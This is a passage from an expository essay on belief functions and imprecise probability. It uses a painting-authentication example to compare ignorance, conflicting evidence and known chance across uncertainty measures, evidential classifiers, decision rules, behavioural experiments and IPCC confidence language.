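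If she used these beliefs as prices, then before the verdict she would sell for 0.9 a ticket that pays 1 if the method is sound. After the verdict she would buy it back for 0.947, losing 0.047 whatever the expert said. The simpler analysis, which leaves the verdict out of the frame, keeps the belief at 0.9 and avoids the loss, but omits what she knows about how unsound methods err.

Updating every member of a credal set by Bayes' rule never produces a sure loss of this kind. Gong and Meng observe that avoiding sure loss and learning from complete ignorance both seem like basic requirements, yet none of the three updating rules they studied meets both. How much each failure matters depends on how the numbers are used. If they are betting prices, a sure loss is unacceptable, while dilation only makes a person decline more bets. Someone who uses an interval to estimate an unknown probability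 has more reason to worry about dilation.

Gong and Meng also draw on Shafer's point that a person needs a *protocol*, a specification of what she could have learned, before she can interpret what she did learn. In the prisoners' puzzle, the missing part of the protocol is how the guard chooses between two true answers.

### Seidenfeld's objection

One could also accept how belief functions represent ignorance but reject their rule for learning. In *Statistical Evidence and Belief Functions*, Seidenfeld (1981) welcomed assigning zero belief to both a proposition and its negation, though he preferred to read these zeros as the lower limits of the probabilities in a credal set. He objected to replacing Bayes' rule with Dempster's.

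His main example concerns two measuring instruments. We know the distribution of each instrument's errors, but not whether the two instruments' errors are correlated. A list of either instrument's errors alone provides no evidence about the correlation, so each list gives a vacuous belief function, and combining the two by Dempster's rule gives another. Yet if we match each error with the other instrument's error on the same occasion, we can learn a great deal about the correlation. Dempster's rule loses this evidence because it works from the two separate belief functions.

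Dividing the evidence differently can also change how much conflict there appears to be. Seidenfeld borrows an example from Shafer's book, in which a bent coin has either a 0.9 or a 0.3 chance of landing heads, and two tosses give one head and one tail. Shafer's method for statistical evidence gives different beliefs depending on whether we treat the tosses as one observation or two:

| Treatment of the two tosses | Belief that the chance is 0.9 | Belief that the chance is 0.3 |
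|---|---|---|
| One observation | 0 | 4/7 |
| Two, combined by Dempster's rule | 2/9 | 6/9 |

Shafer saw an advantage in the second treatment, because it shows that the tosses support different conclusions. Seidenfeld replied that one could then create more and more conflict from the same data. An analyst could compute the share of heads in every second toss, every third toss and so on, turn each summary into a belief function, and combine them all.

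Shafer restricts the rule to distinct pieces of evidence, and in statistics to physically independent observations. This restriction excludes both the lists of errors and the repeated summaries. Walley (1987), in *Belief Function Representations of Statistical Evidence*, later worked out which belief functions allow independent observations to be combined this way, and for which of them the rule agrees with Bayes' rule.

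Seidenfeld's remaining question was how to tell whether evidence is distinct when there is no statistical model. In Shafer's example of the Kansas house, Seidenfeld asked how anyone could know that the stubs of old timber in the attic were independent of the neighbour's story about the quarry office. A Bayesian can at least express any dependence between the two in a joint distribution. If she does not know how strong the dependence is, she can use a credal set containing several joint distributions, although her conclusions may then be very imprecise.

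## How ignorance and conflict are measured separately

Comparing many belief functions requires one number for how much ignorance each contains and another for how much conflict. In the painting example, the masses can almost serve as these numbers. On larger frames, many sets can have mass and the sets may overlap only partly, so researchers have developed measures that sum over all of them.

### Nonspecificity and dissonance

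The usual measure of ignorance builds on the work of the engineer Ralph Hartley, who in 1928 measured the uncertainty of a choice among n possibilities as log₂ n bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one of eight suspects takes log₂ 8 = 3 such questions. Denœux explains why the measure has to be a logarithm. Suppose the suspects come in r groups of s people each. Finding the culprit directly should take as much information as finding the group and then the person within it, so the uncertainty for r × s suspects must equal the uncertainty for r plus the uncertainty for s.

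Dubois and Prade extended this to mass functions by averaging Hartley's measure over all sets with mass:

N(m) = Σ m(A) × log₂ |A|

Here |A| is the number of answers in A, and N is the *nonspecificity*. Mass on a single answer adds nothing to N, because log₂ 1 = 0. If the frame has two answers, N equals the mass on the whole frame, because log₂ 2 = 1.

Yager proposed a measure of conflict, *dissonance*, in 1983:

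E(m) = −Σ m(A) × log₂ Pl(A)

The plausibility of A falls below 1 only if some mass is on sets that contradict A, so dissonance is zero if no two sets with mass contradict each other. The term −log₂ Pl(A) is also the weight of conflict from combining the mass function with conclusive evidence for A, so dissonance is an average of these weights.

In case B, after normalisation, each answer has a mass of 0.474 and a plausibility of 0.526. Each contributes 0.474 × 0.926, and the frame contributes nothing, so the dissonance is 0.877 bits. The table also shows Shafer's weight of conflict between the sources in bits, whereas the earlier figure of 1.66 used natural logarithms.

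| Evidence | Nonspecificity | Dissonance | Weight of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One expert says "genuine" | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Case B: two experts disagree | 0.053 | 0.877 | 2.40 |
| Case C: fair coin | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fair coin, reported by a guide with reliability 18/19 | 0.053 | 0.877 | 0 |

Nonspecificity and dissonance clearly separate ignorance from the other cases. But the case of the two experts and the case of the guide have the same masses, and therefore the same scores on both measures, so only the weight of conflict distinguishes them.

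Denœux shows that *Shannon entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty for probabilities, does not separate conflict from ignorance when applied directly to the masses, as −Σ m(A) × log₂ m(A). A fair coin puts 0.5 on each answer, while an expert whose method has an even chance of being sound puts 0.5 on "genuine" and 0.5 on the frame. Both have an entropy of 1 bit, although nothing in the expert's evidence supports "forged". The dissonance is 1 for the coin and 0 for the expert.

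Dissonance also misses some conflict, because it counts only outright contradictions. Suppose "forged" is split into copies and new inventions, and the evidence puts 0.5 on "genuine or copy" and 0.5 on "genuine or invention". Both sets include "genuine", so the dissonance is zero, even though the sets partly disagree. George Klir, a systems scientist who did much to start this line of research, and Arthur Ramer proposed a measure called *discord* that also counts partial disagreement. In this example, the discord is 0.415 bits.

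Discord also gives 0.067 bits to the single verdict of "genuine", because it treats the uncommitted 0.1 as partly in conflict with that answer. *A Note on the Measure of Discord* (Klir and Parviz, 1992) changed the formula so that a set no longer conflicts with a set containing it. The new version, later called *strife*, instead counts the containing set as conflicting with the smaller one, and gives the single verdict 0.086 bits. Both figures are hard to justify when no evidence supports "forged". Yager's older measure handles this case better.

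### Conflict inside a source and between sources

Dissonance measures conflict within one belief function, while the weight of conflict measures it between two. In case B, neither expert's mass function has any dissonance, so all the conflict is between the two functions. Combining them with Dempster's rule turns that conflict into dissonance within the combined function.

The weight of conflict also includes conflict within each source, so even two identical reports of a fair coin conflict. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) describes a measure based on this effect, *auto-conflict*, which is the conflict mass from combining a belief function with itself. It is zero for a vacuous belief function and for a single expert's verdict, 0.449 for the normalised masses of case B, and 0.5 for the coin. The value depends on how many copies are combined,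 and for the coin it rises to 0.75 with three copies.

An analyst can also check whether two sources disagree by measuring the distance between their mass functions. In 2001, Anne-Laure Jousselme and colleagues introduced a widely used distance that accounts for how much the sets overlap. It is zero for the two identical coin reports and 0.9 for the two experts. But it is also 0.64 between one expert and a person with no opinion, even though that person contradicts nobody. A positive distance together with a positive conflict mass is therefore better evidence of disagreement than either alone.

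### The search for a total

Many researchers have wanted a single measure of total uncertainty that splits into an ignorance part and a conflict part. Jiroušek and Kratochvíl report in *A tribute to Klir's research on entropy for belief functions* that there were five to seven candidates when Klir lectured on the problem in Prague in the early 1990s. In *Uncertainty Measures in Evidence Theory*, Pellegrini and Brunelli (2026) reviewed 65 measures of partial and total uncertainty, 43 of them from the last decade. They explain that researchers can easily construct an example in which a given measure behaves oddly, and then publish a repaired version.

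Most researchers agree that certainty should score zero and that an ordinary probability function should score its Shannon entropy, which is 1 bit for the fair coin. They disagree about how to score total ignorance. *Toward a Characterization of Uncertainty Measure for the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013) lists eight requirements and proves that any measure satisfying them equals Shannon entropy for probabilities and Hartley's measure for sets. Under any such measure, total ignorance about the painting scores 1 bit, the same as the coin.

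Jiroušek and Shenoy (2016), in *Entropy of Belief Functions in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, reject this because a person in case A is more uncertain than one in case C. Dezert and Tchamova (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Measures of Uncertainty of Basic Belief Assignments*, likewise require total ignorance to score higher than every other state on the same frame. Several well-known proposals fail this test:

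| Measure of total uncertainty, in bits | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance plus nonspecificity | 1 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Aggregate uncertainty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deng entropy | 1.58 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Jiroušek and Shenoy | 2 | 1.05 | 1 |

The first row shows the earliest total measure, which María Lamata and Serafín Moral published in 1988. It gives ignorance and known chance the same score, and conflicting evidence a slightly lower one. *Aggregate uncertainty* is the highest Shannon entropy of any probability function in the corresponding credal set. The set includes a probability of one half in all three cases, so they all score 1 bit, and the measure, like a single probability, does not distinguish them.

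Yong Deng introduced Deng entropy in 2016, and many variants have followed. It ranks the three cases sensibly, but it gives 2.32 bits to a belief function with 0.2 on "genuine", 0.2 on "forged" and 0.6 on the frame. By this measure, someone with a little evidence on each side is more uncertain than someone with none.

Jiroušek and Shenoy's own measure adds nonspecificity to the Shannon entropy of a probability function derived from the plausibilities:

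H(m) = Σ P(x) × log₂(1/P(x)) + Σ m(A) × log₂ |A|, where P(x) = Pl(x) / Σ Pl(y)

The first part is meant to measure conflict and the second nonspecificity. Total ignorance gets the highest possible total score, which is 2 bits for the painting. But the two answers are equally plausible in all three cases, so the "conflict" part is always 1 bit, even in case A, where there is no evidence to conflict. It is also 0.44 bits for a single, uncontradicted verdict. This part measures how evenly plausibility is spread over the answers, and the spread can be even because evidence points both ways or because there is none. The total is higher for ignorance than for known chance only because the nonspecificity part is higher.

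Another disputed requirement is *subadditivity*, which says that the uncertainty about two questions together should not exceed the sum of the uncertainties about each. The two questions may be connected, and knowing the connection should reduce the total. Jiroušek and Shenoy give an example in which their measure breaks this rule, with a joint uncertainty of 2.35 bits and separate uncertainties that add up to 2.32. Dezert and Tchamova think the rule should be dropped, because a joint frame has many sets that do not correspond to any pair of sets from the separate frames. They add that subadditivity appears incompatible in general with giving total ignorance the highest score.

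That last claim seems too strong. A measure by Yutaka Maeda and Hidetomo Ichihashi, which adds nonspecificity to aggregate uncertainty, satisfies both requirements, as Jiroušek and Shenoy acknowledge. They reject it instead because aggregate uncertainty treats a belief function as a credal set, which does not fit Dempster's rule. In case B, the first expert's credal set contains probabilities from 0.9 to 1 for "genuine", and the second's contains probabilities from 0 to 0.1. No probability is in both sets, but Dempster's rule can still combine the two verdicts.

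Jiroušek and Kratochvíl (2025), in *About Twenty-Five Naughty Entropies in Belief Function Theory*, checked 25 measures against five properties. A measure should agree with Shannon entropy, be subadditive, and always fall when mass moves from a set to a smaller set inside it. Its scores for separate questions should also add up if the questions are independent, and only if they are independent. None of the 25 had all five properties. Maeda and Ichihashi's measure came closest, failing only the last, but computing it requires solving an optimisation problem for every belief function.

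The same study tested Jiroušek and Shenoy's measure on 2,000 random pairs of mass functions, each made up of a function and a more specific version of it. The more specific version scored lower every time. In a constructed counterexample with five answers, however, moving a mass of 0.02 to a smaller set raised the score from 2.181 to 2.184. Failures this small may not matter to a program that uses the score as a rough guide. Jiroušek and Kratochvíl recommend a fast measure for that purpose, although it lacks some of the properties.

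Pellegrini and Brunelli question the widely accepted view that total uncertainty must be the sum of nonspecificity and conflict. They also argue that the choice of measure depends on how one interprets belief functions, which helps explain why lists of requirements have not settled which measure to use. Even a perfect total would not show how much of the uncertainty is ignorance and how much is conflict, which a user may need to know. For example, 2 bits on Jiroušek and Shenoy's scale can mean total ignorance about two answers or a fair lottery among four.

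### Evidence counts in classifiers

Machine-learning researchers have tested separate scores for ignorance and conflict on real data. A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to classes, such as photographs of paintings to "genuine" and "forged". An ordinary classifier outputs a probability for each class. An *evidential* classifier outputs a count of evidence for each class, and converts the counts into masses in the same way as Jøsang's subjective logic does for balls drawn from an urn. With K classes and a count of e for one of them:

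belief in the class = e / (total count + K)

vacuity = K / (total count + K)

*Vacuity* is the mass on the whole frame and measures how little evidence there is. Subjective logic also defines *dissonance*, using a different formula from Yager's. This score is high when strong evidence is evenly balanced between classes. With two classes, it is twice the smaller of the two beliefs.

| Counts for "genuine" and "forged" | Vacuity | Dissonance | Probability of "genuine" |
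|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 18 and 18 | 0.053 | 0.947 | 0.5 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.020 | 0.980 | 0.5 |

The third row has the normalised masses of case B. Counts of 90 and 10 would give the same vacuity as 50 and 50, but a dissonance of only 0.196.

If the scores work as intended, high vacuity should mark inputs unlike anything in the training data, and high dissonance should mark inputs near the border between two classes, where the classifier is likely to be wrong. *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using Regularized Evidential Neural Networks* (2019) found early support for this. After extra training to shape the network's scores, dissonance was highest along the borders between three classes. Training that targeted vacuity made the network better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, training that targeted dissonance alone made little difference,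 and training that targeted both worked best.

Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data*, tested the two scores on networks of linked items, such as articles that cite one another, in which only some items have a class label. They used each score to detect items that the classifier had put in the wrong class and, in a separate test, items from classes left out of its training. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports the same tests and specifies that the left-out classes were between one and four categories chosen at random.

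The main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen target, such as a misclassified item, scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target, which is one half for a useless score. Dissonance was best at finding errors, followed by Shannon entropy and a standard estimate of randomness in the data, which were about equal. Vacuity and a standard Bayesian estimate of missing knowledge came last. But vacuity was clearly better at finding unfamiliar items across six networks than the competing scores, including the Bayesian estimate, which is also meant to detect missing knowledge.

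These results show that the two scores are useful for different jobs, as the theory predicts, but they do not show that a vacuity of 0.5 means half the necessary evidence is missing. Training examples have class labels but do not indicate how many units of evidence the network should report, so the size of the counts depends partly on the formula the network is trained to optimise.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues developed this criticism in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024). Earlier studies by Viktor Bengs and others had found that these networks' measure of ignorance does not fall to zero even with unlimited training data, although a correct measure would. Shen and colleagues concluded that the methods often do well in practical tests despite measuring uncertainty poorly. A score can rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones without measuring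 how much is known about either. Shen and colleagues found that the methods improve when they also account for uncertainty about the trained network itself, though this requires more computation. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) also argues that such scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

Newer classifiers still use both scores. *EVINET* (2025) uses dissonance to detect likely errors and vacuity to detect unfamiliar inputs in networks of linked items. It notes that earlier models based on subjective logic can be overconfident, and tries to correct this by using surrounding items when counting evidence for each class. *Evidential Uncertainty Probes for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) compares several versions of vacuity on citation, shopping and co-author networks. It ranks the methods across all the datasets, since a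 version that does well on one may not do well on another.

Other papers connect the older measures to the standard machine-learning distinction between *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) matches nonspecificity with epistemic uncertainty and conflict with aleatoric uncertainty, and uses nonspecificity to score classifiers. *Uncertainty-aware quantum machine learning based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (November 2026) similarly associates mass on larger sets with missing information and mass spread over single classes with randomness. Hüllermeier and colleagues had already found, in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), that total uncertainty is difficult to divide soundly into these two parts, both in theory and in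 experiments.

The match holds for ignorance and known chance, since case A has only nonspecificity and case C only dissonance, but it fails for conflicting evidence. Pellegrini and Brunelli give the question of whether a painting is original or counterfeit as an example of epistemic uncertainty. All the visitor's uncertainty in case B is of this kind, because a better examination could settle the question. Yet the normalised masses have a dissonance of 0.877 bits and a nonspecificity of only 0.053 bits, so a program that treats dissonance as randomness would indicate that almost nothing is left to learn.

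## When the difference should change what one does

Suppose a dealer offers the visitor a ticket that pays 1 if the painting is genuine, at a price of 0.5. If she maximises expected value, she multiplies the payment by her probability for "genuine" and compares the result with the price. Her probability is one half in cases A, B and C, so the ticket is worth exactly its price in all three, and she has no reason to treat the offers differently even though her evidence differs.

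### Beliefs and bets

Belief functions give the same answer if she bets by Smets's rule, which shares each mass equally among the answers in its set. The *betting probability* of an answer x is:

BetP(x) = Σ m(A) / (|A| × (1 − m(∅))), over all sets A that contain x

Here |A| is the number of answers in the set A, and dividing by 1 − m(∅) removes any conflict mass. In case A all the mass is on the frame, so each answer gets half of it. In case B "genuine" gets (0.09 + 0.005)/0.19 = 0.5. In case C there is no mass to divide between the answers, so the coin's probability stays at 0.5.

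After a single verdict of "genuine", the betting probability is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, which is also what Bayes' rule gives with an even prior. But if a third expert in case B says "forged", the betting probability of a forgery is 0.913, while Bayes' rule gives 0.95.

Smets separates two levels of thought. At the *credal* level, a person holds beliefs, which a belief function describes. At the *pignistic* level, from the Latin for a wager, she derives a probability from those beliefs in order to act. Smets uses this distinction to answer the *Dutch book* argument, in which Bayesians claim that a person whose prices for betting tickets are not additive exposes herself to a sure loss. Smets agrees that her bets must follow a probability function, but denies that her beliefs must do so before she has to bet.

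Smets derives the equal shares from a further argument. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two friends comes round this evening, and you must buy a drink in advance. You have beliefs about what each friend would like. You could work out betting probabilities for each friend's choice and average them, or average your beliefs first and then work out betting probabilities for the unknown visitor's choice. Smets requires both methods to give the same probabilities. Together with two minor conditions, this requirement makes equal sharing the only possible rule.

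Denœux (2018) reported in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* that few people found this requirement compelling when Smets first proposed it as an axiom. Smets later tried to derive it from the principle of maximising expected utility, but Denœux thinks that argument should be re-examined. Paul Snow also disputed the claim that the two-level model avoids Dutch books. Smets wrote a rebuttal, which never appeared in print.

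Equal sharing also has the same problem as the principle of indifference. If the visitor splits "forged" into copies and new inventions, the betting probability of "genuine" falls from 1/2 to 1/3 in case A. In case B it falls only to 0.491, because little mass is left to share, and in case C it stays at 0.5. In Denœux's example, an investor who knows nothing about three economic scenarios picks the stock with the best average payoff. Dividing one scenario according to whether there is life on Mars changes which stock the investor picks.

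Smets's remedy is to fix a *betting frame*, the list of answers on which a person can place separate stakes, before calculating anything. In an example from Smets, a guard at a power plant sees two unfamiliar alarms. One means that circuit C is in state C1 or C2, and the other that circuit D is in state D1, D2 or D3. The guard's betting probability is 1/2 for C1 and 1/3 for D1. The guard then learns from the manual that C1 and D1 always occur together. Smets sees no conflict, because the guard's belief in each is still zero and only the betting frames differ. But if the guard bought a ticket on C1 for 1/2 and sold one on D1 for 1/3, the guard would lose 1/6 whatever states the circuits were in. The two-level model prevents this only if all the bets use the same frame.

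Shafer (1981), in *Constructive Probability*, attacked the Dutch book argument itself. The argument requires additivity only of someone who must take either side of a bet at her stated rate. Suppose instead that she offers to buy tickets at her rates but may refuse to sell at them. She is then safe whenever some set of probabilities has her rates as its lower limits, and every belief function meets that condition. In case A she would offer nothing for either ticket and lose nothing. (This covers bets made at one time. It does not help the visitor who raises her belief in an expert's method from 0.9 to 0.947 whatever the verdict.)

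Shafer also doubted that setting betting rates is the main purpose of judging evidence. People often want to understand a question before they know what they will do about it, and they form many of their preferences only by choosing. Shafer considered the betting odds that a degree of belief would justify a minor part of its meaning.

### Deciding with caution

A person can also decide directly from belief and plausibility. For each mass, she assumes the worst outcome that its set allows, then averages these outcomes, weighted by their masses. This gives the option's *lower expected value*. Assuming the best outcomes instead gives the *upper expected value*. For a ticket that pays 1 if the painting is genuine and 0 otherwise, the lower value is Bel(genuine) and the upper value is Pl(genuine).

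| Value of the ticket | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0 | 0.474 | 0.5 |
| Upper | 1 | 0.526 | 0.5 |
| By betting probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| With a pessimism of 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.489 | 0.5 |

If the dealer lowers the price to 0.45, a visitor who goes by the lower value buys the ticket in cases B and C but not in case A. Going by the lower value thus changes her decision under ignorance, but it hardly distinguishes conflicting evidence from known chance. Her choice in case B depends on how she combined the verdicts. Under Yager's rule, which moves the conflict mass to the frame, the lower value in case B is only 0.09, so she would decline there too.

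The last row of the table uses the economist Leonid Hurwicz's compromise, which weights the lower value by the person's pessimism and the upper value by one minus that. With a pessimism of 0.5, the differences between the cases disappear. They also disappear under a proposal that Shafer wrote in 1982 and published in 2016, which replaces utilities with goals. The proposal scores an action by adding the belief and the plausibility that the action will achieve a goal. If the goal is to classify the painting correctly, calling it genuine scores 1 in all three cases.

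Other rules allow a person to have no preference. Under *interval dominance*, a person prefers one option to another only if its lower value is at least as high as the other's upper value. Under *maximality*, they prefer it only if the lower expected value of its payoff minus the other's is at least zero. In Denœux's investment example, interval dominance eliminates none of four stocks and maximality eliminates two. Someone who has to buy one stock still needs a way to choose among those that remain.

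The case for Hurwicz's rule over betting probabilities rests on an axiom by the economist Jean-Yves Jaffray. If the worst outcome in one set is at least as good as the worst in another, and likewise for the best, a person who knows only which set the outcome lies in should not prefer the second set. So only the best and worst outcomes in a set count. This excludes Smets's rule, which also gives weight to the outcomes in between.

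Wakker (2000), in *Dempster Belief Functions Are Based on the Principle of Complete Ignorance*, showed a drawback of such rules. Suppose nobody has examined the painting, and it may be genuine, a copy or a new invention. One ticket pays 1 if it is a copy, and another pays 1 if it is a copy or an invention. Both have a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 1, so a person who decides only from the belief function over her winnings must treat them as equally good, even though the second ticket pays whenever the first does and also pays if the painting is an invention.

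Wakker considers this the most questionable consequence of basing decisions on belief functions, though perhaps less serious than it looks, since expected utility also ignores an extra prize in a state with probability zero. But nobody in this example has given "invention" a probability of zero. Betting probabilities on the three answers give the tickets different chances of winning, 1/3 and 2/3, but only by counting the answers on the list.

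### What to find out next

A visitor who is indifferent between the three bets may still prefer one way of learning more to another. Suppose she wins 1,000 euros if she correctly says whether the painting is genuine or forged, and she can make one enquiry before answering. Without the enquiry, her chance of being right is one half in every case.

In case B she could find out whether the first expert's method was sound. Given the disagreement, the chance that it was is 9/19. If so, the verdict of "genuine" must be correct and so will her answer. There is a 10/19 chance that the method was unsound. The first verdict then tells her nothing, which leaves the second expert's verdict of "forged", and that is correct with probability 0.95. With an even prior for the painting, her overall chance of being right is:

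9/19 × 1 + 10/19 × 0.95 = 0.974

She could instead ask a third expert of the same quality. The first two verdicts cancel, so she would follow the third and be right with probability 0.95. The check is therefore worth up to 474 euros to her, and the third expert up to 450.

The gains from the two enquiries do not add together, because once she has checked the first method, a third expert cannot improve her chances of being right on average. If the method was sound, she already knows the answer. If it was unsound, she will say "forged", and a verdict of "genuine" from the third expert would only bring her back to even odds.

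In case A she has no expert whose method she could check, but consulting a first expert would give her the same 0.95 as consulting a third does in case B. She could also look for sales records. If these showed that 80 of the last 100 similar pictures were genuine, she could say "genuine" and be right with probability 0.8. The records would help just as much in case B, where the verdicts cancel.

In case C they would not help, because the coin decided which picture to hang, regardless of the history of other pictures. Testing the coin would not help either, because she already knows it is fair. Unless somebody remembers how it landed, she can improve on one half only by examining the painting.

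| Enquiry | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Check the first expert's method | No expert to check | 0.974 | No expert to check |
| Sales records, if they show 80 in 100 genuine | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Have one more expert examine the painting | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

All these figures come from ordinary probability theory, so an expected-value maximiser has her own reason to care about the difference between the cases. But she cannot calculate the figures from the single number 0.5, because she also needs her probabilities for the experts' methods.

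The normalised masses are also not enough to decide whether to investigate. The guide's report of the coin toss gives exactly the masses of case B, but finding out whether the guide is reliable would not help the visitor call the painting. If the guide is reliable, the chance is one half, and if not, she is back in case A. Two people with identical belief functions can therefore have very different reasons to investigate. The visitor in case B could tell from a conflict mass of 0.81 that something needs explaining, but she can't decide what to check, or how much to pay for checking it, without knowing what each source said and how reliable it was.

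The value of a third expert also depends on the assumption that experts are 95% accurate. If the visitor began with even odds that all of them were guessing, a third verdict would be right with probability only 0.572 and worth about 72 euros to her instead of 450.

### How people respond to conflict

*The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence* (Curley, 2007) bears on whether people treat conflicting evidence differently from missing evidence when they can express the difference. Curley taught 66 graduate students, none of them in law, to describe evidence with mass functions. The students played advisers to a county attorney in a fictional murder case with seven suspects. Each piece of evidence pointed to some of the suspects, such as the three the victim had recently fired. The students judged 18 pieces one at a time, then four pairs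 and 17 sets of three.

When the students judged a single piece of evidence, 95% of their responses put mass only on the suspects it pointed to and on the whole frame. They seldom treated the weakness of evidence against one group as evidence against another. They also became less reserved as evidence came in, with the average mass on the frame falling from 0.53 for one piece to 0.32 for two and 0.20 for three.

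Some of the pairs and triples contained evidence against different suspects. Curley used each student's judgements of the single pieces to calculate how much mass Dempster's rule and Yager's rule would leave on the frame in these cases. On average, Dempster's rule would leave 0.25 and Yager's 0.44, and the students themselves left 0.27. Of 524 responses, 297 were closer to Dempster's rule and 121 to Yager's.

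The responses varied widely around the average, though, and two thirds lay outside the range between the two rules. In 219 cases the students left less on the frame than Dempster's rule would, and in 127 they left more than Yager's. Only 25 of the 66 students were consistent enough to classify. Of these, 17 continued to commit belief to the suspects despite the conflict. The other eight withdrew it, and left an average of 0.56 on the frame where Dempster's rule would have left 0.37. Curley suggests that people like these eight would need more evidence before they acted, but the experiment did not test this.

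The students also tended to move belief from groups to individual suspects, especially when the evidence did not conflict. In those cases, individuals who received any mass received 0.59 on average, compared with 0.32 under Dempster's rule. Curley thinks the students may have been preparing for a decision, since only one person could be guilty. If so, they were doing informally what Smets does with betting probabilities, except that they favoured particular suspects instead of dividing the mass equally.

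The findings from the murder case may not fully apply to the painting. The evidence in the murder case concerned different facts, such as a blood type and a motive, which can all be true together. In case B, the experts contradict each other on the same question, so at least one verdict is false. Curley warns that people may react differently to such contradictions, perhaps by averaging.

In experiments published in 1999, the psychologist Michael Smithson found that people preferred two sources that gave the same imprecise message to two that gave precise but contradictory messages. For the painting, this would mean preferring two experts who both put the probability that it is genuine between 5% and 95% to one who says 95% and one who says 5%. When the outcomes were losses, the preference tended to reverse.

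Prices tell a different story. In a paper in the proceedings published by SIPTA (2009), a society for research on imprecise probability, Smithson and Paul Campbell asked 88 people to price gambles on a deck of 100 cards. Drawing a winning card would pay 10 Australian dollars. Half the design concerned buying and half selling: some participants named the most they would pay to play, and others the least they would accept for a free ticket. There were three kinds of gamble:

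- In five gambles, the participants knew the share of winning cards, which ranged from 25% to 75%.
- In three ambiguous gambles, they knew only a range, such as 15% to 85%.
- In three conflicting gambles, two earlier players disagreed about the share, one saying 30% and the other 70%, for instance, and one of them was roughly right.

Each kind of gamble had an average expected payoff of five dollars. Participants valued the gambles with known odds at 4.32 dollars on average, the conflicting ones at 3.57 and the ambiguous ones at 3.17. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Smithson and Campbell also compared each person's prices with that person's price for a known even chance. Contrary to their prediction, the conflicting gambles lost slightly less value by this measure than the ambiguous ones. The gap between buying and selling prices was wider for conflicting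 and ambiguous gambles than for those with known odds.

The participants were mostly friends and colleagues of one of the researchers, and nobody paid or received any money. The result may also reflect the difference between choosing gambles and pricing them. Smithson and Campbell cite an unpublished study of similar gambles in which people chose the conflicting ones less often than the ambiguous ones. Researchers have long known that people may choose one gamble over another and still put a lower price on it. Smithson and Campbell suspect that the participants marked down both kinds of gamble because some information was missing.

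Professionals seem to dislike conflicting estimates more than imprecise ones. Laure Cabantous (2007) surveyed 78 French actuaries, who set higher insurance premiums when the probability of a loss was uncertain than when it was known. Their premiums were higher still when the uncertainty came from disagreement among experts rather than from an imprecise estimate.

### What such preferences show about rationality

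These experiments show that people notice the differences between the cases and act on them, but not that they are right to do so. Participants in the card games could not question the earlier players or count the cards, so the value of further enquiry gave them no reason to pay less for a gamble with conflicting evidence than for a known even chance. Those who paid less may have been following a habit that is sensible elsewhere, where waiting and asking questions often helps. In a real market, a buyer might also suspect that the ticket seller knows more about the deck than she does.

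Offering a low price does not make someone inconsistent either. If she would buy a ticket for 3.17 dollars and sell it only for more, trading at those two prices cannot guarantee her a loss, as Shafer's one-sided bets show. Her choices may still violate the axioms of expected utility, as people's choices often do with Ellsberg's urn. Whether that makes her irrational depends on whether someone with little evidence ought to follow the axioms, which a survey of people's preferences cannot settle.

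The experiment also doesn't show why people paid less. Smithson and Campbell used only one prize, and all the uncertain gambles centred on a probability of one half. They point out that participants may have marked down the chance of winning, the value of the money or both. A low price is therefore poor evidence of a low degree of belief.

Insurers have a better argument for their premiums. Suppose the probability of a loss is either 1% or 3%, with equal chances. On one policy, the expected loss is the same as with a known probability of 2%. On 1,000 similar policies, the known probability leads to about 20 claims, while the unknown one leads to about 10 or about 30. An insurer has to hold more money in reserve to cover 30 claims, and can reasonably charge for that.

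The same reasoning can justify a higher premium for disagreement than for imprecision. If two experts say 1% and 3% and one of them is right, all the probability is at the two ends. If both say "between 1% and 3%" and every value in the range is equally likely, much of the probability is near the middle, and the variance is a third as large. Smithson and Campbell gave their conflicting gambles narrower ranges than the ambiguous ones to remove this difference, which may partly explain why their participants did not mark down conflict more heavily.

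### Rating evidence and agreement separately

The people who make decisions often haven't studied the evidence themselves, so experts have to make the difference clear in what they write. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has tried to do this. In guidance for its authors in 2000, Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider proposed four labels based on the amount of evidence and the level of agreement. A finding with little of either was "speculative", while one with plenty of evidence but little agreement was labelled "competing explanations". These two labels fit case A and case B quite well.

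Under the guidance that replaced them in 2010, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They can then summarise both ratings in a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If they can estimate a probability, they may add a likelihood term such as "about as likely as not", which means 33% to 66%.

On these scales, the visitor has limited evidence in case A and more evidence but low agreement in case B. In case C she has robust evidence and high agreement that the painting is about as likely as not to be genuine. The likelihood term alone would not show these differences, and neither would any single probability.

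Authors have not always kept to the distinction. In a 2010 review of the IPCC's procedures, the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, criticised the 2007 report on the effects of climate change for expressing high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them. That report used a single scale on which "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The council recommended that all the IPCC's working groups rate evidence and agreement in their summaries.

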